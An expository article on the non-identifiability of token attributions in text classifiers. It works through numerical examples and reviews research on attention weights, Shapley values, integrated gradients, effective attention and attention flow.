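# Why a text classifier's output does not determine its token attributions

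## What a token attribution claims about a classifier's output

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks. When there are only two categories, the network usually reduces the text to one number, its scalar output. This might be the log odds that a review is positive (the natural logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative"). A token attribution is a list of scores, one per token (a word or a piece of a word), meant to represent each token's contribution to that number. Readers usually see it as a heat map, with some words shaded darker than others.

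Developers use token attributions to find out why a classifier went wrong, and people affected by a decision may use them to contest it. Both uses assume that the scores convey something definite about the computation, but often they do not, because many different lists of scores are compatible with the same output, and longer texts allow more such lists. How much this matters depends on what the list is supposed to mean, which people define in several different ways.

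### One review, from words to probability

A classifier that ignores the comma splits the review "slow start, superb ending" into four tokens and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each. An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states, one vector per position. In most networks, a hidden state includes information from other tokens, so the one at "start" also depends on "slow". *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) mainly analyses a simpler case in which the hidden state is the word's own embedding. The example here follows the paper's equations for that case, with invented numbers that can be checked by hand.

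The network computes an attention score for each token, aⱼ = hⱼ·V/λ, where hⱼ is the hidden state, V is a vector learned in training and λ is a fixed scaling constant. Suppose the four scores are 0.69, 0, 1.61 and 0.69. Exponentiating them gives 2, 1, 5 and 2, and dividing by the total of 10 gives attention weights αⱼ of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The weights are never negative and always sum to one. The network uses them to average the hidden states into a single vector, h = Σαⱼhⱼ, and takes the dot product of h with another learned vector, W. The result, s, is the log odds, which Sun and Lu call the "polarity score". A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts it into a probability.

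Since a dot product distributes over a sum, the same output has a second reading:

s = Σαⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ = hⱼ·W.

Each token has its own score, sⱼ, and the output s is the attention-weighted average of those scores. If the scores are −2 for "slow", 0 for "start", 3 for "superb" and 1 for "ending", then s = −0.4 + 0 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.3, and the probability that the review is positive is 0.79.

### Ways of scoring the tokens

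Attention weights are the easiest attribution to obtain because the network has already computed them. Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention conveniently supplies one weight per token, but that people who display it often don't say what they want it to explain. Attention weights have no sign, so they cannot show that "slow" lowers the output. And in a network whose encoder mixes tokens, the weights apply to hidden states, which correspond only loosely to individual words.

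Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a token's embedding shifts slightly. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), an early application to language, approximates the class score by a linear function of the embedding and uses the absolute value of the derivative to measure sensitivity.

A leave-one-out score is the change in a classifier's output when one token is removed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film-review sentences and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, meaning the classifier did better without the word. For example, "revelatory" scored −0.90 in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which annotators had labelled negative.

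*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts Shapley values from game theory. They average the effect of adding a token over all subsets of the other tokens. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline (a reference input such as all-zero embeddings) to the actual text. Both methods make the scores sum to the difference between the output and a reference output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists another family still in use, local surrogates such as LIME, which fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text.

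The table below shows several of these measures for the worked example, all in log odds except the weights. In the Shapley column, an empty text is assigned log odds of zero.

| Token | Attention weight | Token score sⱼ | Weight × score | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.20 | −2.00 | −0.40 | −0.83 | −1.33 |
| start | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| superb | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.31 |
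| ending | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

Every column ranks "superb" highest, but the columns disagree about "ending". It adds 0.20 to the sum, yet deleting it raises the log odds from 1.30 to 1.38, because its share of the attention passes to the remaining tokens and over half of that share goes to "superb". In this model the leave-one-out score is αⱼ(sⱼ − s)/(1 − αⱼ), so any token whose own score is below the average s gets a negative leave-one-out score, even if its own score is positive. The columns are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things about the same computation.

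### What a highlighted word can mean

A highlight on "superb" might mean only that the network gave the word a large weight, which is an intermediate value that anyone with access to the network can read. The weight does not indicate whether the word raised or lowered the output, and it indicates little about the size of the effect, because removing a heavily weighted token whose own score equals the average could leave the output unchanged.

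A stronger reading is that the output would change without the word. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of texts in which people have marked the supporting evidence, measures this as "comprehensiveness". This is the probability of the predicted class on the full text minus its probability without the highlighted words. Removing "superb" lowers the probability from 0.786 to 0.401, a comprehensiveness of 0.385, and changes the predicted class.

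Or the highlight might mean that the word would be enough on its own, which DeYoung and colleagues test separately as "sufficiency". When only one token remains, it gets all the attention, so the output is its own score. "Superb" alone gives a probability of 0.95. "Ending" alone gives 0.73, which is also a positive verdict, even though deleting "ending" from the full review raises the probability, so a word can be sufficient without being necessary. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) argues that ordinary importance scores leave it unclear which of the two they measure. Its case study scored necessity and sufficiency separately for hate-speech detectors to explain why some react too strongly, or too weakly, to the mere mention of a targeted group.

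Most readers probably take a highlight to mean that the word caused the decision. This reading is the hardest to make precise, because a causal claim must specify what changes and what stays fixed. For example, two legitimate interventions on the token "ending" move the log odds in opposite directions. Setting its vector to zero while freezing the attention weights lowers them by 0.20, while deleting the word and letting the weights readjust raises them by 0.08.

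Even when a system guarantees which words its classifier used, those words may not be the reason for the verdict. Some systems consist of a selector network, which picks out words, and a predictor network, which receives only those words, so the highlighted words are sufficient for the prediction by construction. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that the selector could choose the class itself and encode it in the highlight, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for another. To test whether highlights carried such information, they trained another classifier to guess the system's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On a news-topic task where chance performance is 25%, it reached between 35% and 42% for three different systems. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge,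 this does not prove that the predictors exploited the pattern, but nothing in the design rules it out.

### Faithful, plausible, identifiable

An attribution is plausible if it convinces human readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model produced its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two separate, using an imaginary case. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever its classifier is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heat maps and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model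 and not need the explanation.

Faithfulness is harder to define than plausibility because "how the model produced its output" can refer to many levels of detail. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no summary of a large network will ever be perfectly faithful, and they ask for faithfulness to be graded rather than judged as yes or no. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask, and a stated tolerance, which allows for degrees. One of its two conditions is that the scores predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. The leave-one-out column above trivially meets this condition for single deletions, because it records their effects. The weight-times-score column is an exact account of how the network adds up its output, but it meets the condition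 only if the tolerance is generous.

Deletion tests have weaknesses too. A text with words removed may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and Sun also warns that removal can strip out useful context or test only one kind of dependence between words and prediction. There is no agreed replacement. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey they later extended to work from 2025, call the lack of a definitive evaluation framework arguably the biggest issue in explaining search systems.

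An attribution is identifiable if the stated observations and assumptions determine it uniquely. Identifiability does not imply faithfulness, or the reverse. A rule that always gives the full score to the longest word produces an identifiable attribution but provides no information about the model. The weights 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 occurred in the computation, so reporting them is faithful at that level, but nobody could recover them from the output of 1.3. Identifiability therefore depends on whether the observer has only the output, also has the hidden states, or can run the classifier on altered texts.

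### Three sources of non-uniqueness

"Several explanations fit the same output" can describe three situations, which call for different evidence.

**Different weights on the same hidden states.** If the four token scores stay the same and the attention weights are replaced with 0, 0, 0.15 and 0.85, the output is still 0.45 + 0.85 = 1.3, but the heat map singles out "ending" instead of "superb". The trained network would never produce these weights for this review, because its attention scores give different ones. But the substitution shows that the output and the hidden states together do not determine the weights.

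**Different attribution rules applied to one fixed model.** Two rules can give different attributions for the same network, as the columns of the table show. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs go from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credit the whole rise to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that a preference between these answers seems "somewhat subjective". The analyst may also have to make such a choice within a single method. In the worked example, if the analyst freezes the attention weights, the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding is αⱼW, which ranks the tokens exactly as attention does. If the weights can change with the embedding, the gradient gains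 a further term, αⱼ(sⱼ − s)V/λ, and the ranking can change.

**Different models with the same outputs.** Another network could arrive at 1.3 by summing 2, 1, 5 and 2 in one place and −4, 0, 15 and 2 in another, then dividing 13 by 10. It would agree with the original on every possible text but have no attention weights to display. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two such networks should receive identical attributions because credit for an output should not depend on implementation details. That is reasonable if an attribution describes the input-output function, but much less reasonable if it is supposed to describe the computation, which differs between the two networks. In practice, it is more common for two models to agree only on the texts somebody has tried. If "superb" and "ending" always occur together in the test reviews, a classifier that depends on one and a classifier that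 depends on the other may be indistinguishable there, but their outputs will differ on the first review that contains only one of the words. Deletion can expose that difference, but it cannot distinguish models that agree on all texts.

The issue became prominent in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed a film review for which a trained classifier attended mainly to "waste". Replacing its attention weights with ones centred on "was" left the output at 0.01. Serrano and Smith (2019) also manipulated the attention weights of trained text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that substituting weights one text at a time does not show that any trained model would produce the substituted weights.

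## Why one number cannot fix many token weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter did not find Jain and Wallace's substituted heat maps surprising, because a network can combine many token values into the same single output in many ways. The average review in IMDB, a widely used collection of film reviews, has 179 tokens. Similarly, the equation x + y = 5 has infinitely many solutions, which form a line. Each extra unknown adds a dimension to the set of solutions, and each extra independent equation removes one.

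### Counting the free dimensions

In the simplest case, where scores are additive, completeness requires the n token scores to sum to the output minus the baseline output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this equation as the nearest thing the field has to a universal target. But it is one equation in n unknowns, so n − 1 of the scores can take any value and the last one makes up the difference. If the output is 0.5 above the baseline, the scores of four tokens could be 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, or 1,000, −1,000, 0.5 and 0.

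Even a single method can give different solutions to this equation, depending on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider a function that multiplies its two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input when the baseline is (0, 0), but 0 to the first and 1 to the second when the baseline is (1, 0). The output rises by 1 from either baseline, so both attributions satisfy completeness.

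Attention weights have to satisfy two equations. If the token scores sⱼ stay fixed, the weights must sum to one and must reproduce the output:

Σαⱼ = 1 and Σαⱼsⱼ = s.

That leaves n − 2 free dimensions, under two conditions. At least two of the token scores must differ, since otherwise the second equation only repeats the first and n − 1 dimensions stay free. The original weights must also all be positive, because weights cannot go below zero, so a token with zero weight blocks some of the changes that the equations would allow. Networks that exponentiate their attention scores meet this second condition because exponentials are always positive.

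The probabilities of K classes sum to one, so K − 1 log odds against a reference class determine them all. Each of these log odds is a weighted average of its own set of token scores, which gives one equation for the weights. The requirement that the weights sum to one brings the total to K equations. In the general case, where no equation follows from the others and the text has at least K tokens, this leaves n − K free dimensions. An attention layer that passes on a whole vector adds even more equations, which *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) counts by the rank of a matrix.

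The table applies these formulas to the average text lengths in three of the datasets that Jain and Wallace used. All three are two-class tasks, and the last column shows how the result would change with four classes.

| Typical text | Tokens | Free dimensions, additive scores | Free dimensions, weights, two classes | Free dimensions, weights, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from a film review (SST) | 19 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
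| Film review (IMDB) | 179 | 178 | 177 | 175 |
| Hospital discharge summary (Diabetes) | 1,858 | 1,857 | 1,856 | 1,854 |

Extra classes make little difference unless the text is very short. The counts for weights assume that the observer knows every token score. Someone who sees only the output of a two-class classifier knows neither the weights nor the scores, so 2n − 2 dimensions remain free, or 356 for the average film review.

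### Four tokens, one output

Suppose four tokens have the scores 2, 1, −1 and 0, and the output is 0.5. At least four quite different sets of weights produce it:

| Weights | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.5 |
| (½, 0, ½, 0) | 1 + 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| (0, ½, 0, ½) | 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 |
| (¼, 0, 0, ¾) | 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 |

(Exponentiation never gives an exact zero, but it can come as close as one likes.)

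The formula gives two free dimensions here. The null space consists of all combinations of two changes to the weights, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (0, −1, −1, 2). The entries of each change sum to zero, so the total weight stays the same. Their products with the token scores also sum to zero, so the output stays the same too. Starting from equal weights, adding a quarter of the first change gives (½, 0, ½, 0), subtracting a quarter of it gives (0, ½, 0, ½), and adding a quarter of the second gives (¼, 0, 0, ¾).

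Because no weight can be negative, the solutions are limited to a four-sided region of a plane. The first and third weights range from 0 to ½, and the second and fourth from 0 to ¾. Any one token can therefore have zero weight, and any one can have the largest weight. For example, (0.45, 0, 0.4, 0.15) gives the first token the largest weight, while (0.4, 0.15, 0.45, 0) gives it to the third.

An output of 0.5 also does not show whether the classifier averages its token scores or takes their maximum, although the two rules can behave differently as texts get longer. A classifier that takes the maximum would give 0.5 if the scores were 0.5, −3, 0.2 and 0.1. Under this rule, one score must equal 0.5 and the others can be anything up to 0.5, so n − 1 dimensions remain free.

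The corners of the four-sided figure are (½, 0, ½, 0), (0, ½, 0, ½), (¼, 0, 0, ¾) and (0, ¾, ¼, 0), each of which uses just two tokens. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, which is surveyed in *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (De Loera, Goaoc and colleagues, 2017). Under the theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points. Token scores are points on a line, so d is 1 and two tokens are always enough, whatever the length of the text. The proof uses the null space: as long as three or more tokens have positive weight, some change to their weights keeps both the total weight and the average the same. Applying that change until one weight reaches zero removes a token, and the step is repeated until at most two remain.

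The pair is rarely unique. De Loera and colleagues also show that d + 2 or more points always contain at least two such selections. For a single number, any token that scores above the output can pair with any token that scores below it. If 90 tokens in a 179-token review score above the output and 89 score below it, 90 × 89 = 8,010 different two-token heat maps reproduce the output exactly.

### Tolerance and the spread of the scores

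In practice, researchers don't usually require the old and new predictions to be exactly equal. Jain and Wallace accepted alternative weights if the total variation distance between the two predictions was at most 0.01 in classification tasks, or 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible outputs. With two classes, this distance is the size of the change in either class's probability.

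Allowing a tolerance means the output can fall anywhere in a range instead of matching one value, which gives the flat set of solutions some thickness. In the four-token example, log odds of 0.5 correspond to a probability of 0.622, and a tolerance of 0.01 in the probability allows log odds between about 0.46 and 0.54. Weights of (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) are now solutions too, because they give log odds of 0.51.

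The same tolerance allows a much wider range of log odds when the classifier is confident, because the sigmoid flattens out towards 0 and 1. The classifier gave Jain and Wallace's film review, whose heat map centred on "waste", a probability of 0.01. Any probability from 0 to 0.02 is within the tolerance, so any log odds below about −3.9 are too. Substitute weights could move the log odds from −4.6 to −10 and still count as leaving the prediction unchanged.

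A given tolerance adds more freedom when the token scores are closer together. Moving weight δ from one token to another changes the output by δ times the difference between their scores. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) makes this point about attention in language models, where shifting weight between two sources with equal values does not change the attention output. Moving a total weight of δ among any number of tokens changes the output by at most δ times the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the four scores were 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, every possible set of weights would give a probability between 0.617 and 0.628, and every heat map would pass the 0.01 test.

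Trained networks can come close to this situation. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, studied LSTMs, networks that read a text in order and carry a state from word to word. They measured the similarity of the hidden states within a text using conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. Conicity equals 1 when all the states point the same way. It was 0.68 for SST, 0.69 for IMDB and 0.61 for Diabetes, compared with 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02 for vectors pointing in random directions. A weighted average of vectors from a narrow cone stays inside the cone, so very different weights can produce nearly the same average, and hence nearly the same output.

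Mohankumar and colleagues then trained the same kind of network with a penalty on conicity. On IMDB, conicity fell to 0.08, while accuracy dropped only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Randomly shuffling the attention weights changed this network's outputs considerably, whereas it had made little difference to the ordinary network on several datasets. This is good evidence that random weights often work largely because the hidden states are similar. But conicity is an indirect measure, because the output of a two-class classifier depends on the token scores hⱼ·W. Hidden states that point in roughly the same direction can still have different scores if they differ in length or along W.

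Making the states more diverse also doesn't change the number of free dimensions. Shuffling tests whether an arbitrary rearrangement of the weights preserves the output, which is much harder to satisfy than whether some alternative does. There are six ways to place two weights of ½ on the tokens with scores 2, 1, −1 and 0. Two of them give 0.5, and the others give −0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5. Someone using a shuffling test would conclude that this output is sensitive to its weights, even though a targeted search could find infinitely many alternatives that preserve it.

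### When one token is decisive

Suppose one token has a score of 10, all the others have a score of 0, and the output is 9.9. That token's weight must be 0.99, whether the text has 19 tokens or 1,858. The other tokens can divide the remaining 0.01 in any way, which leaves n − 2 free dimensions. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence between any two solutions is at most 0.007, compared with a maximum of about 0.69 for weights in general. So the number of free dimensions is a poor guide to how different the alternative heat maps can look.

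More generally, let M be the highest score among the other tokens. If the output s is greater than M, the first weight must satisfy

α₁ ≥ (s − M)/(s₁ − M).

This bound does not depend on the length of the text, but it no longer holds if a second token scores as high as the output. If two tokens have a score of 10, they need a combined weight of 0.99 but can split it in any proportion, so a heat map could show either one as the reason for the verdict. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes a favourable film review in which several passages would each be enough for a favourable classification. Longer texts have more room for such duplicates but do not always contain them. Jain and Wallace had trouble finding alternative weights for the long discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, and suspected that a few decisive tokens were responsible.

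This exception is weaker if the probability only has to match to within 0.01. Log odds of 9.9 correspond to a probability of 0.99995, and any log odds above about 4.59 give a probability within 0.01 of that. The decisive token's weight could therefore drop to 0.46, and the other 0.54 could all go to one word with a score of 0. That word would then be the darkest on the heat map, although the decisive token would still have to appear on it.

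### One text and all texts

These counts are for one output on one text. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so the free dimensions add up across texts. IMDB's test set of 4,356 reviews, with an average of 179 tokens each, has about 771,000 free dimensions. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that treating each text independently greatly exaggerates the freedom to choose weights.

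In the simple attention model that scored "slow start, superb ending", a single vector V generates the attention weights for every text. Suppose V has 256 components, the size of the hidden states in most of Mohankumar and colleagues' experiments, and the rest of the network stays fixed. Reproducing the outputs for all 4,356 reviews would then impose 4,356 equations on 256 unknowns, far more than the single equation needed to reproduce the output for one review. An alternative that works for every review could still exist, because the equations are not linear, some may be redundant, and retraining could also change the rest of the network.

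New inputs can distinguish explanations that agree on the first input. Suppose four models each use a different set of weights from the table and always apply those weights to the tokens in order. All four give 0.5 for the scores 2, 1, −1 and 0. If a different first word raises the first score from 2 to 4, their outputs become 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 1. Only the first and last models still agree, and a change to the second score would distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unobserved data.

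An analyst can get much more information from even a single text by running the classifier on parts of it. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 15 for four tokens and 524,287 for 19. Sarpong and Commey note in their account of Shapley values that the possible outputs on these subsets, measured relative to the empty text, form a space with 2ⁿ − 1 dimensions. The output on the full text is just one coordinate in that space. An analyst who knows all the coordinates no longer has too few equations but too many, because four additive scores usually cannot reproduce 15 outputs. The analyst then has to choose which features of the classifier's behaviour the four scores should preserve.

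## Proofs that attention weights in transformers are not unique

A single output number provides very little evidence about hundreds of attention weights. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, provide much more evidence because each of their attention heads produces a vector for every token. In 2019, Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that even these vectors do not determine the weights once the text is long enough.

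### From the head's output to its null space

A transformer layer contains several parallel attention heads. Each head computes query, key and value vectors for every token. To find the weight that one token gives another, the head takes the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key, scales and exponentiates it, and normalizes the results so that the weights each token gives sum to one. In a text of d_s tokens, these weights form a square matrix A with one row per token. The head uses each row to average the value vectors, which have d_v components, and then maps the averages back to the full width of the network.

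Let T be the matrix whose jth row is the vector that token j would contribute if it received all the weight. The head's output is then AT. Brunner and colleagues call the weights identifiable if this output determines A uniquely, with T known. Their argument that it often doesn't runs as follows:

1. The values have only d_v components, so at most d_v rows of T can be linearly independent. T also has only d_s rows, so its rank is at most min(d_s, d_v).
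2. Adding a row of changes ã to a row of A leaves the output the same if ãT = 0. These changes form the null space, whose dimension is d_s minus the rank of T. For texts longer than d_v tokens, that is at least d_s − d_v.
3. The new weights must still sum to one, so the entries of ã must sum to zero. This extra equation removes at most one dimension and leaves at least d_s − d_v − 1.
4. Exponentiation makes every original weight strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of the remaining directions keeps them all positive.

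In BERT, a widely used transformer from Google, the values have 64 components and the longest input has 512 tokens. Each row of weights for an input of that length has at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 free dimensions. For a 179-token review, each row has at least 114 free dimensions when the head's output is known, and 177 when only a two-class output is known. For a short text, such as a 19-token sentence, the head's output determines the weights if the rows of T are linearly independent.

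The fourth step is easiest to see with one-component values, such as the earlier token scores of 2, 1, −1 and 0. With weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the output is 1.15. Adding a positive multiple of the null-space change (1, −1, 1, −1) keeps the output at 1.15 but lowers the second and fourth weights. The fourth reaches zero first, when the multiple is 0.05 and the weights are (0.55, 0.25, 0.20, 0). Any smaller multiple leaves all four weights positive.

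However, the permitted step can be tiny. If the fourth weight were 0.0001, the largest step in this direction would be 0.0001. The theorem guarantees infinitely many alternatives, but their heat maps may all look alike, as with one decisive token.

Brunner and colleagues also assume that the observer sees each head's output separately, but the next layer receives only their sum. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that the sum alone does not reveal which head contributed what. This matters less to an analyst who knows the network's matrices. BERT's twelve heads produce 12 × 64 = 768 components, the same as the width of the layer, so the analyst can recover each head's output from the sum if the matrix that combines them is invertible.

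### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into a part in the null space of T and a part perpendicular to it. The null-space part does not affect the output, so they proposed examining only the perpendicular part, which they called effective attention. Any two sets of weights that give the same head output have the same effective attention.

They compared effective attention with raw attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, the null space was empty and the two were identical. Beyond that length, their correlation fell as the texts got longer. BERT adds a [SEP] token at the end of each segment, and earlier researchers had found that heads in the middle layers attend to it heavily, apparently without effect. The [SEP] peak disappears in the average effective attention, which means that most of that attention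 lay in the null space and helps explain why it seemed to have no effect. A peak on punctuation in the last layers also disappears.

In one passage that they examined closely, the weight on [CLS] also vanished. BERT puts this token at the start of the input, and classifiers read its final vector. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) checked both findings on BERT models trained for five language tasks, using the weights that [CLS] assigns in the final layer. [CLS] kept its weight, but [SEP] lost its dominance on every task except SST-2, the only sentiment task.

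They also used a trained network to sort heat maps by overall pattern. On QNLI, a question-answering task, switching to effective attention reduced the share of maps with a vertical stripe, which usually means attention to a delimiter such as [SEP], from 27.9% to 5.1%. On SST-2 the share fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%, so the switch may change little for a sentiment classifier.

Effective attention is not a probability distribution, because its definition does not require its entries to be positive or sum to one. Suppose three tokens have scores of 1, 0 and −1 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which give an output of 0.97. The effective attention is (0.485, 0, −0.485), which gives the same output but sums to zero. It makes the third token look as important as the first, although the third token's attention weight is only 0.01.

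The example also shows that effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all sets that produce a given output, with negative weights allowed. An analyst can calculate it from T and the output without looking at the attention weights. It is unique because the definition selects one solution, which need not resemble the weights that the network used.

### A repair that keeps the sum but not the signs

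In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher tried to restore a proper distribution. Their "efficient attention" removes only the components of the attention weights that affect neither the output nor the total weight, so the result still sums to one. Brunner and colleagues had considered this variant but were unsure how to interpret it.

Naim and Asher also offer a proof that efficient attention can't be negative, but the three-token example contradicts it. Its efficient attention is (0.82, 0.33, −0.15), which sums to one and gives 0.97 but has a negative entry. Choosing the non-negative weights with the smallest sum of squares also gives a unique answer, in this case (0.97, 0.03, 0). But these weights ignore the third token, which the head did use, and triple the head's weight on the second.

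Naim and Asher tested their method on four text classification datasets, using older networks like those Jain and Wallace had studied. Replacing raw attention with efficient attention changed the predictions by a root-mean-square difference of 0.02 to 0.03, which they attribute to numerical error. The algebra already guarantees equal predictions, so this experiment checks the calculation. In another experiment, they replaced each weight with one minus itself, and the predictions changed. This is unsurprising, because the replacement weights for a 179-token review sum to 178 instead of 1.

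### Weights that queries and keys can produce

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues count weights that no head could produce. Before exponentiation, the attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, so if the keys have d_k components (typically 64), the score matrix has rank at most d_k. A head can therefore produce an alternative set of weights only if some score matrix of rank at most d_k generates it.

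To see how restrictive this is, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights that satisfied all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative required a score matrix of rank above 64, which the head could not produce. They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than people had thought, and hypothesized that shorter key vectors make them more so.

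The experiment doesn't show that the weights are unique, because random matrices nearly always have high rank, and a possible alternative would have to be a special matrix. Such alternatives exist when keys and values both have 64 components. If the keys are changed slightly in any way, each token's query has 64 adjustable components, which is generally enough to restore the 64 independent components of that token's output. For a 512-token text, Brunner and colleagues' conditions leave 512 × 447 = 228,864 free dimensions for the whole matrix of weights. Requiring that queries and keys produce the weights still leaves 64 × 447 = 28,608. With keys of 32 components, the equations outnumber the unknowns, which supports the postulate about shorter keys.

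The rank limit also applies to the whole matrix, but a prediction may depend on only one row. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own classifier has a single transformer layer and reads only the first token's output. A matrix with one row has a rank of at most one, so the length of the key vectors places no limit on the weights that determine the prediction.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' more direct solution is to enlarge the values. A standard encoder in their experiments has eight heads with 64-component values and joins the eight outputs end to end. Their modified encoder gives each head 512-component values and adds the outputs. In theory, this makes the weights identifiable for texts of up to 512 tokens. On IMDB, the null space stayed empty only up to about 380 tokens. They suggest this is because longer texts contain more words whose vectors are combinations of others.

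The table gives the test accuracy of both encoders on all ten datasets, for the shortest keys tested and for keys of the usual length.

| Dataset | Standard, 1-component keys | Modified, 1-component keys | Standard, 64-component keys | Modified, 64-component keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.4% | 88.8% | 80.3% | 87.7% |
| TREC | 83.6% | 84.1% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| SST | 64.3% | 59.9% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
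| SNLI | 67.5% | 68.3% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Yelp | 91.3% | 91.4% | 85.7% | 91.0% |
| DBPedia | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| Sogou News | 91.5% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 91.0% |
| AG News | 90.6% | 90.2% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| Yahoo Answers | 69.5% | 69.7% | 61.6% | 68.8% |
| Amazon Reviews | 92.4% | 92.5% | 88.7% | 90.7% |

With 64-component keys, the modified encoder is more accurate on every dataset. With one-component keys, the two encoders are within a percentage point of each other except on SST, where the modified encoder is 4.4 points less accurate. The modified encoder also has more parameters, which Bhardwaj and colleagues think may explain why longer keys reduce its accuracy less. So the table shows that small, one-layer classifiers can have identifiable weights without losing accuracy, but not that identifiability improves accuracy. The approach also becomes computationally demanding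 for long documents, since a 10,000-token document would need value vectors with about 10,000 components.

### Attention flow and its many routes

A deep transformer has a separate set of attention weights for each head in each layer, but a heat map needs one score per input token. Attention flow (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) combines the layers by treating the network as a system of pipes, where the tokens at each layer are junctions and the attention weights are the capacities of the pipes between them. An algorithm finds the largest flow that the pipes can carry between the last layer and the input, and each token's attribution is the flow that passes through it.

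Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow attributions are Shapley values, at least within a layer. Shapley values are unique once the payoff of every set of tokens is fixed. But Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that these payoffs depend on the flow, and the largest flow can often be routed in more than one way. For example, if two tokens can each send up to 0.6 units through a shared connection with a capacity of 0.8, the largest total is 0.8, but the first token can supply anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 of it, with the second supplying the rest.

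To test whether this happens in practice, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht set up the same flow problem in two equivalent ways, with the connections running in opposite directions. The total flow was the same in both, but the attributions differed for every sentence they tried.

Their repair adds a penalty that grows without limit as the flow in any pipe approaches zero or the pipe's capacity. The penalised problem has exactly one solution, and they prove that its flows are Shapley values. The proof defines the payoff of a set of tokens as the sum of their flows in that solution. A token therefore adds its own flow to any set it joins, which makes that flow its Shapley value. The same would be true of any other flow that an analyst picked and held fixed, so the Shapley property is no reason to prefer this one. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) avoids the choice of route by solving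 a separate problem for each token and using only the size of the largest flow, which is always unique. Its payoffs are also sums, so its Shapley result follows from the definition in the same way.

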